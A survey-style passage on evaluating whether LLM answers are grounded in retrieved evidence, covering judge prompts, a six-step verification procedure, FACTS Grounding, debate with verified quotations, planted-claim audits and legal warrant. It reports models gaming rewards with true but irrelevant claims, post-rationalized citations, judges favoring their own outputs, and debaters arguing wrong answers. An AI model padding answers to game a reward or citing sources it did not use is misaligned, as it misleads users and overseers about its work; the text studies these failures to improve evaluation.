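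| What the prompt asked about | Kappa across five wordings, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports the answer | 0.69 |
| Whether the answer matches a correct one | 0.47 |
| All eight qualities tested | 0.40 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the overall figure is 0.24.) Questions about support were the most stable of the eight, but the models differed widely. Kimi-K2.5 had a kappa of 0.90, as high as with an unchanged prompt, while GPT-4o's was 0.55.

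Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, because the five prompts about support don't mean quite the same thing. Three allow "reasonable" inference and two allow only "logical" inference, so a careful judge could accept "You have until March 31" under one wording and reject it under the other. The models also gave scores from 1 to 5, and Fleiss' kappa ignores how far apart two scores are, so a change from 4 to 5 lowers it as much as a change from 1 to 5.

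Subasic and colleagues didn't compare the scores for support with human labels, so their results show how consistent the judges were but not how accurate. A judge could be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example by giving every answer a 5 whether or not the sources supported it.

Averaging the scores from all five wordings improved agreement with people on three other tasks. In one of them, which compared responses with a reference, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.42 with the default prompt to 0.54. Averaging takes five calls to the judge instead of one and, like using a panel of judges, does not correct shared mistakes. The researchers found no feature of the wording, such as giving the judge an expert role or listing the criteria as bullets, that reliably made different models agree.

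### How far wording goes

Even when people find the question clear, a judge may answer it differently than they do. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (*Unjamming Deferrals*, 2026) built JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions, giving each answer 0 to 2 for groundedness in the policy documents and 0 to 2 for correctness. GPT-5.4 then scored the same answers with the retrieved text and three worked examples in its prompt.

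All three people gave the same score for groundedness on 90% of the answers and for correctness on 56%. The table shows how well the judge agreed with them, both for the bot the team deployed and for a version that ran the same language model at full numerical precision. Kappa here gives partial credit for close scores.

| Version of the bot | Groundedness: kappa | Same score | Correctness: kappa | Same score |
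|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.400 | 28 of 39 | 0.144 | 18 of 43 |
| Full precision | 0.389 | 29 of 39 | 0.463 | 30 of 43 |

On the deployed bot's answers, the judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was higher for groundedness than for correctness. On the full-precision version's answers, which people rated more highly, it was higher for correctness. Agreement on groundedness was about the same for both versions, but with so few questions that could be luck. People agreed with each other almost perfectly on how grounded the deployed bot's answers were, while the judge agreed with them only moderately. The question was clear enough for the human raters, so the judge's lower agreement may not be due to an unclear definition.

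Owolabi and colleagues gave two judges the same rubric and the same 954 facts, then compared their verdicts. Of the 760 facts that weren't about values or beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 95.9% supported and GPT-5 judged 96.3% supported. Of the 194 facts about values or beliefs, Gemini judged 84.0% supported and GPT-5 only 62.4%. Under the rubric, activities alone don't establish a value, so hiking every weekend isn't enough to show that a user cares about conservation. The judge still has to decide how much further evidence is enough. No person labeled these facts, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

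Explicitly telling the judge to use only the evidence may not be enough either. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to grade only by the reference answer, but its accuracy still fell sharply when they swapped the references.

Good wording can define support and bring a judge's verdicts closer to those of the people who wrote the definition, but the developer has to measure whether a particular judge follows it. In the shop example, the developer could test the answer "30 days, with a receipt" against the current page, which lacks the receipt rule, and then against a copy that includes it. A judge of support should reject the answer the first time and accept it the second. If it accepts both, it is probably relying on background knowledge about shops.

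## Checking procedures that tie a verdict to the evidence

A prompt can require a judge to copy the words that support each claim, but the judge may invent the words or accept a claim without copying any. A program can enforce part of this instruction without relying on the judge's opinion, by rejecting any claim that has no quotation and searching the source for each quotation.

### A procedure in six steps

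This procedure combines parts that researchers have mostly tested separately.

1. **Freeze the evidence.** Before the model answers, a program saves the exact passages that the model will receive. Every later step uses this copy.
2. **Split the answer.** A model lists the claims, with conditions and exceptions as claims of their own, and marks which words of the answer each claim covers. A program sends the list back if it leaves any words out.
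3. **Attach a passage to each claim.** The judge names a saved passage and copies the words that support the claim. A claim without a passage fails automatically.
4. **Match the quotation.** A program searches for the copied words in the saved passage and fails the claim if they aren't there.
5. **Test whether the passage implies the claim.** A second judge, or an entailment model, sees only the claim and the passage, without the first judge's reasons. A separate check looks for contradictions in the other passages.
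6. **Judge usefulness separately.** Another judge decides whether the answer addresses the question. This judge can reject a supported answer but can't rescue an unsupported one.

A claim like "The page doesn't mention receipts" has no quotation to match, so it skips steps 3 and 4. The judge in step 5 compares the claim with all the saved text.

| Step | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
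|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | A verdict based on a different version of the page | A page that was already wrong |
| 2. Split | An unsupported detail among supported ones | A condition that the model marks as covered but words too loosely |
| 3. Attach | A claim with no evidence | A real passage about something else |
| 4. Match | An invented or altered quotation | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim |
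| 5. Test | A real but irrelevant or misleading quotation | A mistake by the model that runs the test |
| 6. Usefulness | A supported answer that avoids the question | An answer that seems complete but omits something important |

Suppose the shop's assistant says that sale items are final, and the judge attaches "We accept returns within 30 days" as support. The passage exists and the quotation matches, so only step 5 can catch the error. Step 5 uses the whole passage because a quotation can also mislead by stopping early. If the page said "We accept returns within 30 days, except on sale items", the first six words would match but would appear to support returning a sale item, which the shop doesn't allow.

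Steps 5 and 6 still rely on a model's judgment. An entailment model may reject good paraphrases, and a general-purpose judge may accept a claim because it is familiar. Having the judge answer from the passage before it reads the claim could help with the second problem. If several judges vote, step 5 should cover every claim they accept, including those they accept unanimously.

### Verified quotations in debate

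An earlier experiment on debate between models relied on a program to check quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and as unverified if it didn't. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

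After three rounds, the best model judge chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. With only the question and the two possible answers, they scored 48% and 60%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, they scored 54% and 78%.

Khan and colleagues also tested the arguments and quotations separately. Model judges did worse when the debaters could use only arguments, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges did best with only quotations. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, which is a reason to keep the first judge's explanation out of step 5.

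Some model judges believed unverified quotations despite the instruction. A program that deleted those quotations instead of labeling them would have prevented this, but not selective quotation, which was a common problem when a single model argued for a wrong answer. That model could quote passages that seemed to support its answer and leave out those that disproved it. In debates, the opponent could supply the missing passage but often chose poor quotations. Poor quotations from the debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of the human judges' mistakes in debates.

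A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate is most useful when the judge can't read the source, though the judge in a retrieval system can usually read it.

### FACTS Grounding and the evasive answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates support from usefulness in a benchmark of 1,719 examples. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Half of the examples are private so that developers can't train on them.

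A response has to pass two checks:

- *Eligibility*: does it address the request?
- *Grounding*: does the document or request support every claim that needs support? One unsupported claim fails the whole response.

Google DeepMind (2024) describes two checks, starting with eligibility. The final score is the share of responses that pass both, averaged over three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

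The eligibility check is needed because a model can pass the grounding check by saying very little. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this sentence, but the sentence gives none of the reasons. A fuller answer would contain more claims, each of which could fail the grounding check.

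To assess eligibility, each judge lists the instructions in the request, compares the response with a baseline response, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges report major issues. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove the worst responses while keeping the focus on grounding. Disqualifying responses lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

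The filter probably misses many evasive answers. On 450 labeled responses, the judges' miss rates ranged from 63% to 81%. These rates assume that "ineligible" is the positive class in the published table, as the small number of disqualifications suggests. Requiring all three judges to agree can only raise the miss rate. Showing the judges the document as well as the request made them less accurate by the researchers' measure.

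### Choosing the judges and their prompts

Jacovi and colleagues used three models as judges because models tend to favor their own writing. On average, a judge rated its own responses 3.23% higher than those of other models. Averaging the ratings of judges from different companies reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

The researchers tried seven grounding prompts with each judge on about 400 responses that people had labeled. For each judge, they chose the prompt with the highest *macro-F1*. This measure calculates one F1 score for grounded responses and another for ungrounded ones, then averages the two, so the rarer class counts equally:

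macro-F1 = ½ × (F1 for grounded responses + F1 for ungrounded responses)

The table shows the chosen prompts and four of the others.

| Judge | What the prompt required | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded responses accepted | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A label for each sentence (chosen) | 70.2 | 45% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A separate verdict on each piece of the response | 68.9 | 21% | 22% |
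| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Labels with excerpts from the document (chosen) | 71.5 | 56% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same, then a second check | 64.9 | 37% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Labels with excerpts (chosen) | 69.7 | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | The same, then a second check | 57.6 | 18% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | One verdict on the whole response | 51.5 | 94% | 1% |

Of the seven prompts tried with GPT-4o, the one asking for a single verdict on the whole response had the highest plain accuracy, even though it led the judge to accept nearly everything. Choosing prompts by macro-F1 ruled that one out but still favored lenient prompts. Grounded responses outnumbered ungrounded ones by about six to one, so a modest rise in the false-alarm rate added many wrong flags and lowered the F1 score for the ungrounded class. Choosing by balanced accuracy would have changed the prompt for both Claude and Gemini, and would have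 cut Claude's false-accept rate from 45% to 21%.

The second check in the table closely resembles step 5. A new call to the model receives only one sentence and the excerpt that the judge attached to it, and answers yes or no. This check reduced false accepts for all three judges but raised false alarms by 13 to 22 points. Some of the extra false alarms may have come from sentences that were unclear on their own or needed evidence from elsewhere in the document. Step 2 therefore uses claims that make sense by themselves, and step 5 uses the whole passage.

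The judges' errors also narrow the range of scores on the leaderboard. If the three judges made mistakes at the rates in the table, a model whose responses were all ungrounded would still score about 45% before disqualification, and one whose responses were all grounded would score about 89%.

### The second version and its scores

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same examples and the two checks but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly revised the prompt. On 320 newly labeled responses, the new judges had macro-F1 scores of 65.3 and 65.2, while the three old judges scored 53 to 60 with the old prompt. These scores can't be compared with the first version's scores of about 70, which came from a different set of responses.

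The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 51% of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 about 32%. GPT-5's results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the old prompt, it accepted about 72% of the ungrounded responses. The share of grounded responses it rejected rose from 7% with the old prompt to 27% with the new one.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, would hold the private examples and run the tests. The next table shows the December 2025 scores of eight of the fifteen models, along with their accuracy on a separate test of factual questions they had to answer from memory.

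| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 61.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on knowledge but came fourth on grounding, and o3 scored far higher than Claude 4.5 Opus on knowledge but 26 points lower on grounding. The two judge models came second and third on grounding, but each supplied half of its own score, so self-preference may have raised their results. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. The top scores are lower than the first version's 83.6%, but the judges also changed, so this doesn't show that models became less grounded.

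### Showing the judge how people marked similar answers

A judge can also learn the standard from examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, which shows the judge other models' answers about the same source. People have already marked the unsupported parts of those answers and the relevant parts of the source.

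The main test used FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each. Its creators had picked articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed. For each summary, the judge received the other nine summaries of the same article, with their labels. With these examples, OpenAI's o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The best method without examples, which used the same model and a FACTS Grounding prompt, had 68.8%. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the small Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve.

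These figures leave out two kinds of summaries: those with questionable additions and those with additions that the annotators called benign because they were true but not in the article. Over all the labels, o3-mini's decisions were:

| Human label | Summaries | Accepted by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 87% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 396 | 19% |
| True but not in the article | 84 | 60% |
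| Questionable | 67 | 43% |

The judge was about three times as likely to accept a true addition as an ordinary unsupported one, even though it could see the article and the marked examples. Some of its apparent mistakes may come from the labels, because human annotators also disagreed about these summaries. When Tamber and colleagues counted both ambiguous kinds as errors, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%, still well above the FACTS Grounding prompt's 65.2%.

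FaithJudge also outperformed that prompt on three RAGTruth tasks, by 4 to 10 points. With more examples, the judge found more errors but raised slightly more false alarms.

The method needs human labels for each source. That's practical for the shop's returns page, because thousands of customers ask about the same text, but not for a system that retrieves new documents for every question. FaithJudge could also approve a summary that just copies the article, so usefulness needs a separate check.

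### Building the evidence trail while the model works

Attaching evidence after a model has written its answer can turn into a search for anything that looks relevant. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), designed for models that analyze data, instead records the evidence while the model works.

Suppose a model analyzes the shop's refund records. VeriGraph builds a graph in three ways:

1. When the model runs code, a program automatically records which data and earlier results went into each new result.
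2. The model can *bind* a result to a claim, such as "Refunds took 4.2 days on average". The program rejects the claim if the result doesn't exist.
3. The model can *infer* a new claim from earlier ones, such as "Refunds are slower than last year", and must list the claims it used and explain the step.

The model then selects the claims for its answer, and the program traces each one back to the original data. Anyone who doubts a conclusion can look for the exact calculation or inference that went wrong.

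The program checks that the result cited for a claim exists, but not whether it supports the claim. If the model attached "Deliveries took 4.2 days on average" to the refund result, the program would accept the claim. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave that check to a later judge or auditor.

VeriGraph was tested with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to use it. A language model then measured the share of claims in each answer that the recorded evidence supported. VeriGraph's rate was 87.6%, compared with 78.5% for the best alternative, GPT-5.4 with ordinary code tools. Its overall task score was 73.7, about the same as the 73.2 for Claude 4.5 Opus with those tools. The difference in support rates partly reflects how much evidence each system exposes, since the measure counts only support that appears in the record.

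Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome lowered the share of the model's claims that were supported from 85.3% to 76.5%, and its overall score from 70.4 to 65.4. The full method also rewarded code that ran successfully and inferences that a separate verifier accepted.

A version that skipped training on complete examples had the highest support rate, 95.0%, but an overall score of only 37.8. It could attach claims to data but often couldn't complete the task. As with the evasive answer, a high support rate didn't make the output useful, so developers need to measure support and usefulness separately.

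### Separating what a system observed from what it inferred

For systems in which several AI agents investigate a technical failure and write a report, Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes giving different labels and weights to claims taken directly from evidence and claims a model has guessed. For example, "The refund left our account on March 3" may come straight from a payment record, while "It should arrive by March 5" is a model's guess.

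A judge sorts the report's claims into four groups: grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary, which means a compatible alternative view. It also labels the type of evidence, such as a tool's output, general knowledge or the model's own inference. If W is the total weight of the claims in a group, the score is:

S = (W(grounded) + W(complementary)) / (W(grounded) + W(complementary) + W(ungrounded) + ρ × W(contradicted))

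In the experiments, ρ was 0.5. The system releases a report that scores at least 0.80, rewrites one that scores from 0.65 up to 0.80, and investigates again if the score is below 0.65.

The labels are useful, but the formula can give too high a score to a report with unsupported or contradicted claims. If observations have a weight of 1 and inferences 0.4, a report with two supported observations and one unsupported inference scores 2/2.4, or 0.83, and the system releases it. With equal weights, it would score 0.67 and need rewriting. The low weight was supposed to express distrust of inferences, but it also means that an unsupported inference lowers the score less. A contradicted claim also lowers the score less than an unsupported one. A report with three supported observations and one unsupported observation scores 0.75, but if the evidence contradicts the fourth observation, the score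 rises to 0.86.

In a test with 200 claims from FEVER, Kamelhar had a model write reports that each included a supported claim, a plausible unsupported inference and a confident overstatement. A rule that rejected any unsupported claim should have released none of the 200 reports, but the system released 135 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 24 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Kamelhar also had Opus grade 50 of the reports that GPT-5.4 had judged. The correlation between Opus's grades and the system's scores was −0.24, with a confidence interval that just included zero, so a high score didn't indicate a faithful report. One reason was that GPT-5.4 often counted statements such as "the passages don't mention this" as well grounded, which raised the scores of reports that also contained invented claims. On single claims, where the writer hadn't planted errors, the correlation was +0.53.

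A developer could keep the labels and drop the score. A program could label a claim as observed only if the claim links to a saved record, as in VeriGraph, and show readers which claims are inferences. The strict rule about unsupported claims would then apply to both observed and inferred claims.

### Auditing the judge with planted claims

Kamelhar's test also shows why an audit needs planted errors. When he didn't ask the writer to plant errors, the average score was between 0.96 and 0.99 with each of the four judges, which revealed almost nothing about how the judges would handle a bad report.

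A standing audit regularly mixes cases whose correct verdict is known into the judge's ordinary work. To make these cases, auditors could start with answers that a person has confirmed are supported, then change either the answer or the source passage.

| Change | Answer | Passage | Right verdict | A wrong verdict is a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "30 days" | Current page | Accept | False alarm |
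| Swap the passage | "30 days" | Copy that says 14 days | Reject | False accept |
| Plant a claim | "30 days, with a receipt" | Current page | Reject | False accept |
| Plant a claim and its evidence | "30 days, with a receipt" | Copy that adds the receipt rule | Accept | False alarm |

Each answer appears once with a passage that supports it and once with one that doesn't, so a judge that ignores the passage can't do better than chance.

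The planted claims should be believable and written in the same style as the rest of the answer. Some should be true, since FaithJudge often accepted true additions. Others should come from mistakes the shop's own assistant has made, because errors that a model invents may be unusually easy to spot. A person should also check a sample of the cases, because when McKenna and colleagues replaced premises at random, almost a tenth of the new ones happened to support the claim.

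The shop should record false accepts and false alarms separately for each kind of change. A combined score can stay the same while one error rises and the other falls. A judge can also seem to improve at catching planted claims just because it is flagging more claims overall, as Kumar and colleagues saw when they gave a judge the wrong document.

A small audit can't prove that a rare error never happens. If the judge accepts none of n planted claims, its true false-accept rate p could still be as high as the value that gives this result 5% of the time:

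(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 planted claims without a false accept, the false-accept rate for claims of that kind could still be about 3%, or about 0.3% after 1,000.

The audit should run again whenever the model, the prompt or the retrieval system changes, and it should record which judge actually produced each verdict. During Kamelhar's larger experiment, a login problem caused four runs meant to use different judges to switch silently to the same simple set of rules. The results looked like agreement between independent models until he noticed identical patterns in the saved output.

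## What a judge of support still misses and what it costs

A judge of support can pass every audit in the last section and still approve an answer that misleads a customer, because it doesn't check the passages themselves. A real quotation can support a false claim, as GopherCite's answers about Red Bull and firemen showed. The judge will also reject some correct answers, which can do more harm than the errors it prevents.

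### Evidence chosen to fit the answer

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described both the appeal and the weakness of judging support. They trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references, which people used to rate the answers' accuracy. It's hard to judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, since it may be technical, subjective or vague. It's much easier to judge whether sources support the claim, and to write clear rules for doing so.

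But the same procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. When asked whether you will succeed at something if you dream of it and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

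Suppose the shop's returns page says "We accept returns within 30 days", and a separate terms page excludes opened headphones. A customer asks about opened headphones. The assistant runs its own search, saves only the returns page, and answers yes. Most judges would accept that answer. Freezing the evidence preserves the assistant's selection, and checking the other saved passages for contradictions can't find a page that the assistant never saved. If the shop also trains the assistant on the judge's verdicts, the training will reward searches that miss the terms page.

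A system can also miss evidence by accident. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) built a system for a competition in which models answer questions about research papers and cite the page that contains the answer. An early version showed its model four pages from each paper. In 45 of 97 cases, annotators had marked none of those four pages as evidence. The model could have returned nothing, but did so in only 14 of the 45. It cited a wrong page in 24 and, helped by a list of the paper's tables and figures, a right one in 7. Chauhan fixed this by showing the model the whole paper, a median of about 19,000 tokens.

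A judge's verdict also depends on the collection it searches. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked claims from AI-written biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported.

Nakano and colleagues suggested using debate to counter selective references, with models trained to find evidence for and against a claim. But opponents often quoted poorly in the debates about short stories, so the shop could instead run a second search, which the assistant doesn't control, to look for exceptions.

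### Whether the source has the authority to support the claim

A source can be real and relevant and still not settle the question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day deadline. The rule exists, but its next part gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

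Taranukhin and Shwartz define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the court, the date and the stage of the case. A claim is warranted if its authority passes five tests. The last column of the table applies them to the invented shop.

| Test | Legal question | How an answer about returns could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Is there such a rule, case or quotation? | The shop never published the cited page |
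| Supports | Does the source establish the claim? | The page doesn't mention sale items |
| Applies | Does it cover this court, these parties and this stage? | The page covers online orders, but the customer bought in the store |
| Current | Was it in force on the relevant date? | The shop has since cut the period to 14 days |
| Has the status claimed | Is it binding, or is it a dissent or a commentary? | The assistant presents a customer's forum post as shop policy |

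They separately judge whether the system responded in the right way, such as by answering, narrowing the claim, asking for a missing fact or correcting a false premise.

For a pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six legal questions: one that applied a familiar default rule, one that refused, and one that stated only what the law supports. All six default answers passed the checks for existence and relevance, but five failed the check for warrant. The exception was the answer about an appeal against a private company, where 30 days was correct. The refusals made no unwarranted claims, but all six failed as responses because a more useful answer was available.

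The pilot used answers written to trigger particular failures, so it shows how the labels work but not how often real systems fail. It is also weaker evidence of a difference between warrant and support than the five failures suggest. Two of the five answers cited no source, and passed the existence check only because they contained no invented source. An ordinary judge of support would have rejected both. It would probably also reject the answer about the federal agency if given both parts of the rule.

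The pilot's question about abortion law gives a better reason for the extra tests. The default answer applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs*. A judge with only the text of *Casey* could accept that answer, because the text was written before *Dobbs*.

Checking all this takes time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for a benchmark of 250 questions, and suggest lighter checks for tasks such as explaining vocabulary. Without these checks, users have to do the work themselves. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a user of a legal research tool may have to work out whether a cited passage is the court's ruling or a non-binding remark, and whether it is still valid. The shop has a simpler problem and could label each saved passage with its date, author and the purchases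 it covers, then give the judge those labels as part of the evidence.

### Correct answers that the check rejects

Chauhan's final system checked its own answers. A model read each answer and the extracted text of the pages it cited, with instructions to treat claims that were true but not stated in that text as unsupported. On the development questions, it found support for 39 of 67 answer components. The table shows the 41 components that were multiple-choice answers.

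| Verdict of the check | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Unsupported | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| All | 37 | 4 | 41 |

Accuracy was 37/41 (0.902) when the system did not enforce the check. Leaving the 16 unsupported answers blank would have lowered it to 22/41 (0.537).

The competition scores both a blank and a wrong answer as zero, so withholding a wrong answer gains nothing and withholding a correct one loses a point. Even a perfect check therefore can't raise the score by withholding answers.

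The score couldn't rise because of the scoring rule, but it fell so far because 15 of the 16 unsupported answers were correct. If the competition subtracted points for wrong answers, enforcing the check would raise the score only if the penalty for one wrong answer exceeded the points for 15 correct ones. Such a penalty might be reasonable for questions about drug doses, but hardly for a quiz about research papers.

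Chauhan concludes that support and correctness were close to independent in this data. On free-form answers, 8 of 14 supported answers were correct, as were 5 of 12 unsupported ones. The model may have recalled some of the papers from training. But it was also given whole papers, with tables and figures as images, while the check used only the extracted text of the cited pages, so some of the "unsupported" answers may have rested on real evidence that the check didn't have. Chauhan runs the check in reporting mode, which records the verdicts without withdrawing any answers. The shop could do something similar by releasing low-stakes answers with a note that it hasn't confirmed them.

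Training a model to give supported answers doesn't have to reduce accuracy in the same way, because training can change an answer instead of deleting it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a search agent rewarded for reasoning that stays true to the information it retrieves. On general questions, its average score for this kind of reasoning rose from 0.734 to 0.853, and its answers also became more accurate.

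### Penalizing "I don't have that information"

Passages often cover only part of a question. A student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score they need, and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the passages answer only the first two. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two models on 30 such cases and scored each part of the question separately.

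Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims when answering 71% of the question parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and say what it didn't cover, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The added sentence also raised the share of covered parts that Llama failed to answer from 1% to 7%.

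The standard faithfulness score from RAGAS, a common tool for evaluating retrieval systems, could have hidden this improvement. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and arithmetic on figures in the material. Mohammadi compared its scores with his own labels on 20 responses from an earlier version of the test. RAGAS gave every response less than a full score, including the five he had judged free of unsupported claims. If anything below a full score counts as a failure, all 20 failed, so RAGAS agreed with him on only 15. His own judge, which had a separate label for correctly withholding an answer, agreed with him on 19.

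The errors that remained after the added instruction were mostly small exaggerations. For example, one answer gave 6.5 as the required English score, when the material said only that "most programmes" require it. These errors were hard to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, found an unsupported addition in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17% and 19%. Mohammadi wrote the cases and the rubric and did all the labeling himself, so another person might label some answers differently.

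### Which inferences should count

A judge that rejects any answer reached by arithmetic is too strict for most purposes. If the returns page gives 30 days and another page says the period starts the day after purchase, a customer who bought a coat on March 1 has until March 31. Neither page contains that date, but it follows from the two pages and the purchase date in the customer's question.

A judge that compares each claim with one passage at a time would miss this. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in systems that answer questions about long past conversations, where the necessary facts may be spread over several records. Their method assembles the records into a set before answering.

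A practical rule would be to accept an inference if every fact it uses is in the evidence or the customer's question and a reader could repeat the step. This rule allows the March 31 deadline but excludes "You'll need a receipt", which relies on a belief about what shops usually require. Taranukhin and Shwartz likewise accept a legal inference when the source's own definitions, cross-references or exceptions lead to the claim. Advice needs a different rule. Mohammadi doesn't count a suggested next step as a claim unless it states a fact, so "Check with the store first" would need no support, but "Check with the store, which can extend the deadline" would.

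### Rewarding supported but irrelevant claims

The padding problem with faithfulness scores also arises in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long answers with fewer false claims, using a method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. A program splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. If T is the number of claims and S the number supported, then:

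reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R

R, which is meant to keep answers relevant, is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The released settings are λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the middle term, which rewards detail, is zero.

Adding a supported claim changes the first term from S/(T + 1) to (S + 1)/(T + 2). Because S can't be larger than T, this always increases the term, even if the claim is irrelevant to the question. The table applies the formula to four invented answers to a request for a garden designer's biography.

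| Answer | S | T | First term | μ × R | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true sentence about the designer | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A biography with two unsupported claims | 8 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| The same biography with ten true but irrelevant claims added | 18 | 20 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Thirteen true claims about garden design in general | 13 | 13 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |

The last answer earns the most and doesn't mention the designer.

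Chen and colleagues knew about this risk. In an early experiment, their model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with a long series of correct facts about immigration law. When they used only the first term, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the trained model's answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, and 68.1% of claims were supported.

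Amatya and colleagues had less success with the relevance term when they repeated the training, though they used only about a tenth of the original steps. In one run, they left the term out by mistake. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model from that run replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. After they restored the relevance term, the reward still rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims.

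Such claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies. They were at least as common, at up to 46%, in those of the other trained models that wrote long answers. The experiment therefore shows that the reward favors these claims, but not that it made them more common.

One possible fix is to multiply the first term by R instead of adding a small bonus, so that an answer the judge doesn't prefer earns nothing. This resembles the eligibility check in FACTS Grounding, and it would depend just as heavily on the judge of relevance.

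### Citations the model didn't use

A passage can support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. Some systems write the answer first and then search for something to cite, so their citations can't be faithful. A model that reads the documents first can still answer from memory and attach whichever document seems to fit, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

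They tested for this in Command R+, a model made for retrieval, by copying a few words from its answer into another document and asking the question again. The model cited that document for the statement 12% of the time when the document was random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how often it would have cited the altered passage without the added words. In their main test, the added words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on RAGTruth. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that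 summary instead. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may instead just be following the instruction to use the passages, since the added words are in it. A careful judge of support would reject the cartoon citation, because a plot summary with four stray words doesn't establish who played the Joker. It can't detect when a citation supports the answer but had no influence on it.

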